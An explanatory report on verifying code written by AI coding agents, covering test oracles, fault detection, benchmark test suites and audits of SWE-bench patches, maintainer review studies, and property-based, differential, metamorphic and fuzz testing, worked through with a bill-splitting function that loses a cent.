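# Checking AI-generated software with executable oracles, test suites, coverage measures and canary analysis

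## What an oracle is, and where each check sits

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and deciding whether it behaved as it should. Whatever makes that decision is a *test oracle*, or oracle. It can be a table of known answers, a second program that computes the same thing, a rule that every output must obey, or a person looking at a screen. An *executable oracle* is one that runs as a program and returns its verdict without human judgement.

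Language models now write much of the code that companies ship, often faster than people can read it, so companies rely more on automated checks to show that the code works. Many of these models act as *coding agents*, which edit files, run tools and respond to the output in a loop. This report covers four kinds of check. A test suite is a collection of tests, each pairing an input with a check on the result. Other tools generate their own inputs, thousands if necessary, and check the program's behaviour on each one. Coverage and mutation scores measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Canary analysis takes place at release, when a company sends a small share of its live traffic to the new version and compares its measurements with those from the old one.

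### Inputs, expected results and the oracle problem

Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) points out that the test `assert mult(2,3) == 6` does two things. It calls a function on a particular input, then compares the output with an expected result. Programmers write these steps together and easily forget that they are separate, but they raise different difficulties. A computer can produce many inputs unattended, but a person or program still has to know the right output for each one.

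That difficulty is usually called the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the problem of distinguishing, for a given input, the desired behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong. They describe it as a bottleneck because decades of progress in generating inputs automatically did nothing to help check the outputs. A University of Washington lecture on testing mostly covers inputs, on the grounds that the oracle problem is "too hard".

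Barr and colleagues trace the term "oracle" to Howden's 1978 paper, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. In a 1981 passage that the testing blog DevelopSense reproduces, William Howden wrote that testing needs some mechanism outside the program for judging whether its output is right. Tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design can all serve this purpose. Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs have no such mechanism, because people write them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Weyuker thought that testing these programs could still be useful. A tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. A second, independently written version of the program can also serve as what Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, since a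 disagreement between the two versions means that at least one of them is wrong.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where oracles get their information. The largest group, 317, dealt with oracles that come from a formal *specification*, a statement of what the program is meant to do. Another 245 dealt with oracles that testers derive from something else, such as documentation, past runs or an earlier version of the same program. Only 76 concerned failures that can be recognized without a specification, such as crashes, and the remaining 56 looked for ways to cope when no automatic oracle exists and a human must judge. Formal specifications are rare in practice and go out of date quickly, which is why derived oracles matter so much. Language models have recently become another source of expected results. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto,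 Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 articles on the use of these models in testing and made oracle generation a separate category.

### A bill that loses a cent

Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that splits a restaurant bill. The function takes a total in cents and a number of people, *n*. It must return *n* shares, each a whole number of cents, that add up to the total. The agent writes this:

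```
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The double slash divides and rounds down, and the function returns *n* copies of the result. For 100 cents in 4 shares it returns 25, 25, 25 and 25, which is correct. For 100 cents in 3 shares it returns 33, 33 and 33, which adds up to 99, one cent short. Later sections apply each check to this function.

Programmers would call this a bug. Praphamontripong (2026) avoids that word in the course slides *Faults, Errors, Failures* because it does not distinguish between three things. A *fault* is the mistake in the code, here the missing step that would hand out the remainder. An *error* is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces while the program runs. A *failure* is wrong behaviour observable from outside the program, such as three shares that add up to 99.

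The example also shows how an oracle can go wrong. Suppose a tester records 34, 33, 33 as the expected result for 100 cents in 3 shares, and the oracle accepts only that list. It will reject a correct function that returns 33, 33, 34, although the specification does not state who pays the odd cent. An oracle that only counts the shares will make the opposite mistake and accept 33, 33, 33. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first mistake a *false alarm* and the second a *miss*, terms it borrows from decision theory.

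Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, put the same distinction into logic. Write *o(t, p)* when oracle *o* passes program *p* on test *t*, and *corr(t, p, s)* when the program really does satisfy specification *s* on that test. Then:

- an oracle is *complete* if *corr(t, p, s)* implies *o(t, p)*, so that it passes all correct behaviour and raises no false alarms;
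- an oracle is *sound* if *o(t, p)* implies *corr(t, p, s)*, so that it passes only correct behaviour and misses nothing on the tests it runs.

Neither completeness nor soundness is enough on its own, since an oracle that passes everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Staats and colleagues observe that testers usually aim for completeness and that oracles in practice are rarely sound, because most check only part of what a program does. The common assumption that a program is at least correct on the tests it has passed therefore holds only if the oracle is sound.

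Michael Bolton, writing on DevelopSense, goes further and objects to defining oracles by correctness at all. A calculator that displays the right answer in white on a white background produces correct output but is useless. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, so a pass means only that the oracle found no problem on that occasion. It is safer to read a pass from any of the checks this way.

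### From fault to detection

A faulty program can run for years without anyone noticing, because a fault makes a test fail only if four conditions are met. Researchers call this the RIPR model: the test must reach the faulty code (reachability), running that code must put the program into a wrong state (infection), the wrong state must spread to an output or to the program's final state (propagation), and the oracle must check the part that is wrong and report it (revealability).

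Every call to the bill-splitting function reaches the fault, because the function has only one line. With 100 cents and 4 people, every value it computes is still correct, so the fault causes no error. With 3 people, the list of shares is wrong, and the error reaches the output because the function returns that list. The test then fails if its oracle adds up the shares and finds a cent missing, but passes if the oracle only counts them.

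Praphamontripong's example shows a chain that breaks at the third stage. A function counts the zeros in a list but mistakenly starts at the second entry. Given the list 4, 6, 0, its internal state is wrong from the start, but it still returns the correct count of 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it skips the only zero and returns 0. A tester who tried only the first list would have run the faulty line and seen the test pass.

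Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how often each link breaks by making more than 43,000 small deliberate changes to ten open-source projects and following the effects through 1.1 million test runs. Once a test had executed a change, the program's state went wrong in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the project. Once the state had gone wrong, the error survived to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. The last link was noticeably weaker, because tests often didn't check for errors that were within their reach. In one example, the altered code charges a subscription customer for a month and then wrongly cancels the membership. The test passes because it checks only the payment and the remaining balance, which are both right. Among the changes that no test caught, between 18.5% and 89.4% left traces in the program's state that a more thorough oracle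 could have detected. Artificial changes differ from the mistakes that programmers or models make, so the exact rates may not carry over. This concern applies less to the weakness of the last link, which depends on what the tests check.

Nobody can rate a set of tests without knowing which oracle goes with it. Staats and colleagues show this with a toy program that should output, at each step, the number it received one step earlier, but mistakenly doubles each number as it stores it. There are 100 possible inputs. With an oracle that checks only the output, all 100 one-step tests together never detect the fault, because the doubled number has not yet been output. If the oracle also checks the stored number, they are certain to detect it. A single random two-step test detects the fault 99% of the time with the first oracle and 99.99% of the time with the second. The 100 short tests are therefore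 worse than the one longer test with the first oracle, but better with the second.

### Regehr's case for executable oracles

Most of this theory is older than coding agents. John Regehr turns it into a rule for using them in the March 2026 essay *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*. Regehr, a computer scientist who has worked mostly on tools for software developers, finds that agents do good work at superhuman speed on some tightly constrained tasks but produce tasteless or nonsensical code elsewhere. Because nobody can trust an agent to choose well when it has the option of doing something poorly, Regehr recommends that developers "take away the freedom to do the job badly".

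A *degree of freedom* is any aspect of the software that matters for its use and that no check constrains. Regehr regards an ordinary test case as the simplest executable oracle and a weak one, even in large numbers. He cites Claude's C Compiler, an AI-written program that passed a large test suite but still had serious faults. Tools that each do the job of a vast number of test cases constrain an agent far more. Checks can also constrain properties other than correctness. Counting the machine instructions a program executes can serve as an oracle for speed, and a coverage tool can expose code that never runs, which agents tend to leave behind.

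The essay's best evidence comes from a narrow task in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler sometimes works out in advance which bits of a number are certain to be 0 or 1. For each operation, such as addition, it needs a small function that takes the certain bits of the operands and returns the certain bits of the result. The function must be sound, meaning it never calls a bit certain when it could vary, and should be precise, meaning it finds as many certain bits as it can. Regehr asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write such functions, and the results were "not bad" but not great. Regehr then gave Codex one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision. The new functions were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or from the research group's own automatic methods.

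The two oracles worked because requiring both soundness and precision left little room for a trivial answer. Either oracle alone would have been easy to satisfy, since a function that never claims certainty is perfectly sound, and a function that need not be sound can easily be precise. This is one expert's experience with one kind of task, which is unusually favourable because both qualities have exact definitions that a machine can evaluate. Regehr presents zero degrees of freedom as an aspiration and knows of no useful oracle for some qualities, including good architecture.

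### When the checks run, and what they judge

Regehr means oracles that an agent can run while it works. Ideally they are fast, deterministic, local and easy to interpret, because the agent will act on the results. For example, a message that 100 cents split into 3 shares adds up to only 99 is much more useful for fixing the code than a bare report of failure. Regehr suggests that the agent should work on correctness first in this loop and on speed in a later phase.

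The next opportunity comes when the agent has finished and someone must decide whether to merge the change into the team's shared code. There is time then to run the full test suite, do longer runs with generated inputs, and measure the tests themselves. The last opportunity is the rollout, when the new version, the *canary*, handles a small part of the live service while the old version, the *control*, handles the rest. If the new version does worse, the company returns to the old one. A canary meets almost none of Regehr's conditions because it needs real users, its measurements fluctuate, and its result arrives long after the agent has stopped work.

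| Check | Usual time | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | While the agent works, and before merging | The program's behaviour on fixed inputs |
| Oracle that generates its own inputs | While the agent works, and in longer runs before merging | The program's behaviour on many new inputs |
| Coverage and mutation scores | Before merging | The tests |
| Canary analysis | During rollout | The difference between two versions on live traffic |

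In the online discussion of the essay, some readers objected that if people must constrain an agent so tightly, they might as well write the program themselves. The bill-splitting function suggests that this need not follow, because a rule that the shares must add up to the total is easy to state and leaves open how to compute them. Another commenter replied that software teams have always needed good checks, and that automated canary analysis, extensive testing and coverage checks are all forms of executable oracle. In the commenter's view, agents only make the need more extreme, because a team that waits for human reviewers loses the speed it wanted. The commenter would take human judgement out of validation but keep it in design and specification.

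Treating test suites, coverage measures and canary analysis all as oracles is an attractive way to unify the field, and the literature gives it some support. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle broadly enough to cover observations such as running time, and they allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. They also note that testing a new version against its predecessor uses the predecessor as the oracle, which is close to what a canary does. Regehr lists coverage tools among the oracles.

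Staats and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish oracles from coverage criteria. In their definitions, an oracle takes a test and a program and returns a verdict on the program's behaviour, while a coverage criterion returns a verdict on a whole set of tests. Mutation testing involves both the tests and the oracle, since it checks whether together they can detect planted faults. A canary judges the difference between two populations of requests, and nobody may know the right answer to any one of those requests. All of these checks can run without a person and end in a pass or a fail, but their shared name does not establish that their passes are all evidence that the program does what its specification requires.

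## Test suites with fixed examples, and what a pass shows

When a coding agent changes a program, two groups of tests are used to check the change. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. If they do, this shows that the change does at least part of the requested task. *Pass-to-pass* tests, or regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass on the new code. Passing them shows that the change has not broken the behaviour they cover. A change passes the suite only if every test in both groups passes.

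The best-known coding benchmarks work this way. SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the pull request, the proposed change that the project's developers used to resolve the issue. These tests are held out, meaning the model cannot see or run them while it works. Much of the evidence on how far to trust a test suite comes from SWE-bench and its successors, because thousands of AI-written patches have been run against the same tests.

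### A suite that the faulty function passes

Suppose a developer prepares three fail-to-pass tests for the bill-splitting function:

```
assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
assert split_bill(5000, 2) == [2500, 2500]
```

All three tests fail before the agent's change, because the function does not exist yet, and pass afterwards. The company's older tests check menus and taxes and never call the function, so they pass both before and after the change. A function that loses a cent when three people split 100 cents therefore passes the whole suite.

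The oracle in these tests compares the whole list, so it is strict enough to catch a missing cent. But every total divides evenly, so the function never rounds anything away and never enters a wrong state. A hundred more examples of the same kind would also pass. With three people, two out of every three possible totals trigger the fault, yet someone writing examples by hand can easily miss them all, because totals that divide evenly make the expected result easy to work out. Hand-picked examples also give no basis for a bound on how often the function fails in use, because such a bound requires inputs drawn at random. A fourth test, `assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100`, would detect the fault without specifying who pays the odd cent.

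### What a pass is worth

A pass on a suite with gaps is still evidence. Its strength depends on two numbers: the share *q* of candidate programs that are correct before anyone runs the tests, and the share *m* of wrong programs that pass anyway. Papers on code generation usually call *m* the false-positive rate; in the terms of the previous section it is the rate of misses. If correct programs always pass, Bayes' theorem gives

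*P(correct | pass) = q / (q + (1 − q) × m)*

If 600 of 1,000 candidate programs are correct, and a suite passes all of these and 20% of the wrong ones, then 680 programs pass and a passing program is correct with probability 0.88. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, the same suite passes 100 correct and 180 wrong programs, and the probability drops to 0.36. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of wrong programs that pass. Here it multiplies them by five, which still leaves the odds low if they were very low before the test. With tests of equal quality, a passing program is therefore less likely to be correct when the task is hard than when it is easy, and when a weak model wrote it than when a strong one did.

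The 20% is an assumption, and some suites do better. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the share of incorrect solutions that passed every test on 257 programming problems. It averaged 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% with generated tests added. If 10% of candidates are correct, that improvement raises the probability that a passing candidate is correct from 0.57 to 0.84. Extra tests cannot increase the number of incorrect solutions that pass, but they can reject correct ones. On 134 of the 257 problems, the new tests rejected some solutions known to be correct.

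The formula needs a second correction when tests can raise false alarms, because correct programs then sometimes fail. *CVeDRL* (2026) works this out for model-generated tests, which may themselves be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that correct code passes such a test, and *c* the average share of the program's branches that the tests cover. In the paper's analysis, a pass raises confidence in the program only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). At 80% coverage, correct code must therefore pass a test more than about 56% of the time for a pass to count in the program's favour.

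### Keeping the candidate that passes

A developer can have a language model agent write ten versions of a function, run the suite on each and keep the first that passes. Generating more versions makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't make a passing version more likely to be correct. For a given task, if the attempts are independent, the first version to pass is correct with the probability in the formula above, however many attempts came before it. With the bill-splitting suite, for example, if nine of ten versions round down and lose cents, all ten pass, and the suite can't distinguish the correct one from the rest.

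If the model cannot do the task at all, *q* is zero and every program that passes is wrong. With a miss rate of 20%, ten independent attempts will still produce at least one pass 89% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of short programming problems. They used the original tests to accept programs, then checked those programs against the much larger test sets that the EvalPlus project added in 2023. Weaker models produced wrong passes at higher rates than stronger ones. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrong passes,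 and extended it to a third benchmark, CodeContests.

Long searches make the problem worse because passes that take many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where *q* is low. Easy tasks usually yield a pass on the first try. Stroebl and colleagues assigned each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong pass a penalty between 0 and 8. With any penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and it was zero for weak models with high penalties.

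The reason follows from the earlier arithmetic. If a wrong program does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, using a program that passed is worthwhile only when the odds that it is correct exceed *c* to 1. Those odds are 7.5 to 1 in the example with 60% correct candidates. In the example with 10% they are 0.56 to 1, so the developer would do better to use nothing, even if a bug does no more harm than a working function does good. The models in this experiment are now old, but newer models also face a ceiling, which only a better suite or a better model raises.

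### Accepted patches that fail stronger tests

EvalPlus set the pattern for studies that add tests to a benchmark and count how many previously accepted programs then fail. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus's extra tests cut pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP by 15–20%. Recent studies do the same for SWE-bench, which uses real programs and tests written by working developers.

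Existing tests could have caught some of the misses. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in their pull request. When the researchers ran each project's whole suite on patches from three coding tools, 7.8% of the patches the benchmark had accepted failed.

Other patches are wrong but pass every test the developers wrote, because developers write tests to confirm their own fix rather than to rule out every wrong alternative. One SWE-bench task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which must be done as text. The developers' test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion that a numeric password needs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found these patches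 by adding a test with a password that was not text. Li and colleagues describe another Django task, in which changing one function's output breaks a second function that reads it. The official test checks only the first function, so a patch that left the second one broken still passed.

To find such gaps systematically, Li and colleagues altered the developers' own fixes so that they behaved differently, then ran the official tests on the altered versions. In 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality, at least one altered version still passed. The team then wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Tests by Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of the patches that the top 30 agents had submitted and the benchmark had accepted (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell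 from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but not the edge cases. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier study, had found 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on a related set, SWE-bench Lite, partly by repairing the program that reads the test results.

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. All these studies use the developers' fix as a reference implementation, but a patch that behaves differently may still do everything the issue asked for. Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. They inspected 77 of these by hand and could call only 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, including those that failed the projects' own suites. Yu and colleagues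 found that their method had produced over-strict tests for 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%; without the 53 tasks, the figure is 15.2%.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real violations from harmless differences. One AI agent reads the task description and a patch that the benchmark has accepted, lists the separate requirements, and writes a test for each one the patch may violate. The test counts only if the reference implementation passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then compares the test with the task description alone and discards it if it checks for something the description does not require. When a requirement is only implied and most models overlook it, the method treats this as a flaw in the description and still accepts the patch.

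This audit refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 accepted patches by models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the tasks asks for a way to overwrite a list in steps, including backwards. An accepted patch goes wrong when a user assigns a list to its own reversal, because it changes the list while still reading from it. The official tests always supply the new values as a separate list, so, like the evenly divisible bills, they don't trigger the fault.

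The refuted share differs enormously between benchmarks, from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon. It would be natural to conclude that SWE-bench Verified has much better tests. The counts that Yao and colleagues give suggest otherwise once they are set against all attempts, including the failed ones:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Correct after the audit | Wrong attempts that passed the official tests | Passes that survived the audit |
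|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 74% | 24% | 92% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 53% | 25% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 36% | 24% | 71% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 26% | 27% | 56% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 16% | 23% | 46% |

The miss rate is about a quarter on every benchmark, a little worse than the assumed 20%. The share of correct attempts varies, and where it is lower, a pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct, as in the two worked examples. The calculation treats every attempt that failed the official tests as wrong and every pass that survived the audit as correct. If some of those failures were correct or some of those passes were wrong, the true miss rate would be higher. If the audit mistakenly rejected correct passes, it would be lower. The samples from SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon are also small, at 55 and 28 passes. Still, three of the benchmarks have tests that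 their makers wrote from scratch, and these let through about the same share of wrong attempts as the tests that SWE-bench took from pull requests.

Studies estimate that 7.6%, about 11% or almost 20% of accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. The estimates differ partly because the studies looked at different agents, but the studies also disagree about what counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues object that tests derived from the reference implementation can reject patches for choices that the task left open, such as the wording of an error message. Their own method can make the same mistake. A cheaper version of it, which reuses each new test on all other patches for the same task, refuted many more patches, but the full audit agreed with only 49% of those refutations. The same language model, GPT-5.5, produces both the tests and the reviews, and it evidently has difficulty deciding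 what a vague task description requires.

Writing the tests after seeing the patch seems to help find more violations. On three of the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues' method, which fixes its tests in advance, found only 9.9% of the violations that the full audit found. A fixed suite catches the mistakes its writers anticipated, but agents also make mistakes that the writers did not anticipate.

### Tests that reject correct patches

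Suites also fail correct programs, and two audits by OpenAI in 2026 looked mainly for that. The first, in February, concerned SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and OpenAI called these tests "narrow". In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention, and OpenAI called these "wide". Both kinds are too strict, since they reject correct work. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

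In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task's tests cover all three issues fixed in the original pull request, but its description covers only one.

These 138 tasks are not a representative sample, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are likely to have over-strict tests and unlikely to have tests that are too loose. Still, the roughly 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed, even though three experts per task had already tried to remove such flaws. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

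OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then examined these and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Most of the flaws were again over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which made the benchmark unfair to correct solutions. This time the audit also counted tests too loose to catch an incomplete fix. The agents found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4%.

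Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as valid only if its tests accept every solution that follows the instruction and reject all others, so the tests must be a complete and sound oracle. Applying this standard, the engineers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The largest group, 247 tasks, had defects in the grading software or its environment. Another 141 had tests with unstated requirements. Only 34 had insufficient tests. In one of these, a task to build a cache, a version that never stored or returned anything passed. The engineers generally discarded tasks with insufficient tests instead of writing better tests.

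Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This is good evidence that the revised tests rarely reject correct work, but weaker evidence that 99.4% of the patches are correct. Yao and colleagues' audit of the original version refuted 219 accepted patches, with two attempts per task, so at least 110 tasks had let a wrong patch through. Dan and colleagues removed far fewer tasks for that reason. They also confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but a half-finished fix is harder to catch.

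### What maintainers would accept

A patch can meet every stated requirement and still be unwanted by the project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which together supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

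Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. For the main comparison, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted all the others as rejected. On this adjusted scale, the automatic grader's pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

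The gap appears in all three projects, so the direction of the result is solid, but the size of the gap is less certain. It ranges from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, which had a single reviewer, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in a baseline measured on 47 patches. Results were similar under a more lenient standard that counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

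Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were poor code, such as code that was too wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. The test suite missed the first two kinds of problem. The third concerns maintainability, which the tests were not designed to measure, so the 24-point gap does not estimate how many patches that pass the tests malfunction. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more passing patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that failed to fix the issue.

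METR also looked for correct patches that the grader had rejected. Among 31 failed patches for 27 issues, it found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had selected tasks on which a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample either, since they came from a pilot and a later check.

The maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would normally demand, but each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR saw signs that the maintainers'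 acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that had led the field at their release.

All five models date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects them to. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly.

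## Oracles that generate their own inputs

A fixed test suite contains only inputs that somebody thought of. Checks that generate their own inputs need another source for the expected behaviour. Property-based testing takes it from a general rule, differential testing from a second program, and metamorphic testing from the program's own output on a related input. Fuzzing usually checks only that the program does not crash.

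### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a developer writes a generator of random inputs and a rule, or *property*, that every output must obey. For the bill-splitting function, the specification supplies an obvious rule:

```
for _ in range(1000):
    total = randint(0, 100000)
    n = randint(2, 10)
    assert sum(split_bill(total, n)) == total
```

The test doesn't require the correct share for any one person. The faulty function breaks the rule whenever the total doesn't divide evenly among the *n* people. One total in *n* divides evenly, which averages about 21% for groups of 2 to 10, so the function breaks the rule on about 79% of random bills. The three hand-written tests in the previous section all missed the fault, but three random bills would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

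The first failing input might be 48,213 cents split among 7 people, which is hard to reason about. Most property-based testing tools therefore *shrink* a failing input by trying smaller values and keeping any that still fail. Here they would end at 1 cent split between 2 people, for which the function returns two shares of 0 cents.

The method detects only faults that break the rule being checked. The faulty function always returns *n* shares, and no two differ by more than a cent, so a developer who checked only those two properties could run a million bills and see no failure. Checking only the sum would also miss some faults, because a function that charges the first person the whole bill and everyone else nothing still satisfies that rule.

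### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and reports any difference. The second program supplies the expected behaviour, and if developers trust its outputs, it is a reference implementation. For the bill-splitter, it could be this correct version, which hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

```
def split_reference(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
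    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

A correct function that gives the odd cent to someone else would cause a false alarm if the tester compared the lists directly. Sorting both lists first prevents this.

Compiler testers have the same problem on a much larger scale. They look for *miscompilations*, in which a compiler silently translates a valid program into one that behaves wrongly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables. The tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. This works only if the program has exactly one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program may do anything. It also leaves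 52 other choices to the compiler. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding both.

Csmith found more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. With at least three compilers, a majority vote shows which one is probably wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a version of Csmith for graphics processors that found more than 50 bugs with "no false alarms to explain away", which came as a revelation after years of work on formal verification.

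An older version of the same program can also serve as the reference. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of the Ladybird browser who used AI to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, then confirmed that both versions produced identical syntax trees and bytecode. This comparison shows that the translation is faithful, but it doesn't reveal faults in the original, because a faithful translation reproduces them.

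### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing runs one program on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. The tester needs neither the right answer nor a second program. For example, if a restaurant bill goes up by one cent, the sum of the shares must also go up by one cent. The faulty function always breaks this rule because it makes all *n* shares equal, so the extra cent raises their sum by either nothing or *n* cents.

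Other relations that look just as sensible miss the fault. For example, if the bill goes up by *n* cents, each share should go up by one cent, and the faulty function satisfies this relation on every input. An error that affects both runs equally also goes undetected, so a function that loses exactly one cent on every bill satisfies both relations.

Compiler testers use a metamorphic method called *equivalence modulo inputs*. They take a program and an input, change the program in a way that cannot affect its result on that input, for instance by deleting code that never runs, and check that the compiled versions give the same result. As *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) points out, the method depends heavily on the changes being harmless. It has still been very productive. In *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a discussion on the LLVM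 compiler project's forum, one participant counts 1,602 reported bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

### Fuzzing with crash detectors

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs. Many fuzzers start from valid examples, alter them, and keep the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code. The usual oracle is whether the program crashes, and *sanitizers* make this check stricter. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops a C program as soon as it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch, even if the program would otherwise have kept running.

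This oracle doesn't depend on what the program is for, so it can test almost anything, but it cannot detect a wrong answer. A fuzzer could run the bill-splitter for a year with one or more people and never report the missing cent. With zero people, the function crashes on a division by zero, which is a fault only if a caller could pass zero. Agents that run fuzzers have to make the same judgement about the crashes they find. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), weaker models tend to report crashes that nobody could cause under real conditions.

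Developers can give a fuzzer a better oracle by adding assertions to the program, so that the fuzzer does property-based testing. If the bill-splitter checks before returning that its shares add up to the total, and crashes if they don't, the fuzzer can detect the lost cent.

### Claude's C Compiler

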